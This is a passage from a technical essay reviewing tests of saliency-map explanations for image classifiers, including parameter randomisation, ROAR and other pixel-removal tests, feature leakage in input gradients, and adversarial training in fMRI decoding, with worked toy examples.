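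- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition.
- They paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of the two determine the label.

Guided Backprop passed on these tasks. For example, with the paired photographs, its map of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its map of an untrained network highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient did equally well, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

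Their examples show that Guided Backprop can respond to learned weights, but Adebayo and colleagues found that it hardly did so on ordinary photographs, so it still isn't safe to rely on there. A failure is therefore best read as applying to a particular combination of method, network and task. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) takes the same position.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also object to randomisation tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that Guided Backprop did worse than three gradient-based methods on these tests, but was clearly better at finding regions that change the output when covered.

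Their first objection is that random noise scores well on the test. The usual similarity measure, SSIM, compares small patches of two maps and depends on the covariance between them. If a method drew a new random map every time, the covariance between its maps would be about zero, so it would pass almost perfectly without using the network.

Their other objection is that the cascade leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no later layer can respond to it either, whatever its weights, so a correct map must give the patch a low score both before and after the later layers are randomised. Connections that skip layers have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a 34-layer ResNet, the new logits were still correlated with the old ones. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps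 change in the cascade, but it doesn't account for a map that stays the same when every layer is random.

The choice of similarity measure can also reverse a test's result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own map. After complete randomisation, this map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a clear failure. But the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 10.9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. Positive values are enough to raise the cosine similarity of two maps, just as they raised the signal-to-noise ratio of Grad-CAM.

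Researchers still use these tests, but with more caution than in 2018. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists parameter randomisation as a test of fidelity to the model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both tests necessary but not sufficient. The examples of the digits and the patch of grass show that "necessary" is too strong if it means that every correct map must change a lot.

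### Deleting the top-ranked pixels

Removal tests check the ranking of pixels more directly. An analyst replaces the highest-ranked pixels, usually with an average colour, and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. Accuracy should fall quickly if the ranking is good.

Deletion tests are hard to interpret because a photograph full of grey dots is unlike anything the network has seen before. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deleted 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, and accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than from lost information.

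They made this retraining into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. On three sets of photographs, the input gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two related methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

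### What retraining measures

The three-pixel example shows why a poor ROAR result doesn't prove that a map misdescribes its network. Let each image be a(1, 1, 0) + b(0, 1, 1), where a and b are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the score be a + b. The models (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both predict the score perfectly. The table gives the share of the score's variance that each model fails to explain after an analyst sets some pixels to their average.

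| Pixels removed | Original model (0, 1, 0) | Original model (1, 0, 1) | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both outer pixels | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Middle and first | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A correct map of the model (1, 0, 1) ranks the outer pixels first. Removing them ruins that model's predictions, but a retrained model uses the middle pixel instead and predicts just as well, so the correct map gets the worst possible ROAR score. A wrong map that ranks the middle and first pixels highest gets a better score. The last column is the same for both original models because it depends only on the data. Retraining can produce any solution that the remaining pixels allow.

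*GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in a dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that redundant inputs can hide a drop in accuracy, but argue that when accuracy does drop, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. In the table's counterexample, removing the first pixel after the middle one raises the retrained model's error from 0 to 50 per cent, although the original model (0, 1, 0) never used the first pixel.

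The artificial data with which Hooker and colleagues validate ROAR also illustrate the difference. Only four of the sixteen inputs carry information about the class, but all sixteen contain the same source of noise. A least-squares model generally uses the other twelve to cancel that noise, which makes them suppressor variables. The original model's accuracy drops quickly when they are deleted, while a retrained model cancels the noise within the remaining four inputs and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues treat the early drop as an error of the test without retraining. It is an error if the test is meant to identify the inputs that carry information about the class, but it correctly reflects the original model's use of the deleted inputs.

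### Blurring a map improves its score

The shape of the deleted area also affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting pixels that use neither the network nor the content of the image. Accuracy after retraining on bird photographs with half of the pixels missing was 71 per cent if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28 per cent if they formed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels can supply the information lost from a scattered pixel but not from the middle of a large hole.

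They then blurred existing saliency maps without using the network. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such side effects, in 78 of 81. Some of the improvements were small.

This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels. The deleted area can also reveal the class, for instance by tracing the outline of a bird, a further complication that Schwenke and Atzmueller mention too.

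Removing a region without retraining at least tests the network that the map is meant to explain. If the output changes, the network responds to that region, although perhaps only because the damaged image is unlike the images it was trained on. If the output barely changes, the network does not need the region for that image, and a map that shows it as indispensable is wrong.

A map can pass these tests and still be wrong about the world. The gradient maps of (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) would each pass the randomisation and removal tests for their own model, but at most one of them can show the true coefficients. Label randomisation has the same limitation. Suppose a hospital stamps a mark on the scans of its sickest patients. A network trained on the real labels may learn to use the mark, but one trained on shuffled labels probably won't, because the mark no longer predicts the label. The map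 would then differ between the two networks and pass the test, even though it highlights the mark instead of signs of disease.

### Gradients of ordinary and robust networks

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small ones. They trained one network on images reduced to their top-ranked pixels and another on images reduced to the same number of bottom-ranked pixels, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking gives an average difference of zero.

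Among ordinary networks, the difference was positive for a small network trained on photographs of house numbers and no better than random for one trained on images of clothing. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever the images kept less than 40 per cent of their pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training increased it.

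Because this measure relies on retraining, it can't show which pixels the original networks used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which pixels the networks used. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class, and the other a meaningless square pattern. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

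Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they fixed the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted the digit and little of the pattern. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting with a very wide network. There, a classifier with the largest possible margin can have equally large gradients in every block where the signal might appear, and zero gradients in blocks where it never does.

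A small calculation shows what is going on. In their simplest dataset, one of the first five inputs is 1 or −1, which is the class, and all the other inputs are zero. Two models that classify every example correctly are:

- f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.
- h(x) = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + g(x₃) + g(x₄) + g(x₅), where g is zero between −½ and ½ and has slope 2 outside that range, so that g(1) = 1 and g(−1) = −1.

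For the example (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the gradient of f is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the gradient of h is (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The gradient of f is correct, since raising any of the five inputs would raise f, but it doesn't show which input determined the output for this example.

If an adversary can change every input by up to 0.35, the limit Shah and colleagues used in their experiment, the output of f can fall from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which is the wrong class. The output of h can fall only to 0.30. Adversarial training therefore favours models like h, whose gradient maps are cleaner, but h's map is no help in explaining f.

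### Adversarial training as a penalty

For a linear model, adversarial training closely resembles a penalty on the coefficients. If the adversary can change an image by a pattern of length at most ε, the output can move by at most

ε √(β₁² + … + βₚ²),

so training against the worst case favours coefficients with a small sum of squares, as ridge regression does. If the adversary can instead change each pixel by at most ε, the output can move by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the lasso penalty. Among the perfect fits in the three-pixel example, the first adversary leads to (⅓, ⅔, ⅓) and the second to (0, 1, 0). The choice of adversary thus fills in what the data leave open.

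McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, applied adversarial training of the first kind to models that used brain activation maps to identify which of seven tasks a person was doing, such as a language or gambling task. The activation maps came from 965 people in the Human Connectome Project. The researchers scored each saliency map by its correlation with two reference maps. The first was the person's activation during the task minus their average activation over all tasks. The second was the difference in activation between two tasks, which shows what would have to change to turn one activation pattern into the other.

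McClure and colleagues first tried both scores on simulated images with three classes and nine small active regions, where every model classified the test images perfectly. When the regions stayed in the same place, a simple classifier that compares an image with the average of each class produced the best maps on the first score. When they moved each region by up to one pixel for each person, adversarially trained networks produced the best maps on both scores. With the real scans, the simple classifier produced the worst maps on the first score.

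On the real scans, the adversarially trained convolutional network had significantly better maps than every other model and method on both scores. Its accuracy did not reflect this. It classified 98.07 per cent of the test scans correctly, compared with 98.39 per cent for the same network without adversarial training and 97.43 per cent for a linear regression, and none of these differences was significant. The most accurate model, at 99.19 per cent, was an adversarially trained linear network, whose maps were worse. In the earlier preprint, *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gradient times input had the lowest scores of all the methods, and SmoothGrad improved on the plain gradient but less than adversarial training did. All these differences had p-values below 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons.

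The scores measure how closely a map resembles differences in brain activity, not how faithfully it describes a network. McClure and colleagues calculated the reference maps by subtracting scans, without using any model, and each network's gradient already described that network's sensitivity exactly. In the simulations the two goals are nearly the same, because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and the best classifier's weights follow the differences between the classes. Noise in real scans is correlated between voxels, so an accurate network may need suppressor voxels, and a correct map of that network would score lower for showing them.

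The result is good evidence that adversarial training helps a network's gradients resemble task-related activation. This resemblance is useful when a person has been scanned during only one task, so no subtraction is possible. But adversarial training doesn't help explain a network that a hospital already uses. To benefit from the cleaner map, the hospital would have to switch to the adversarially trained network for its predictions.
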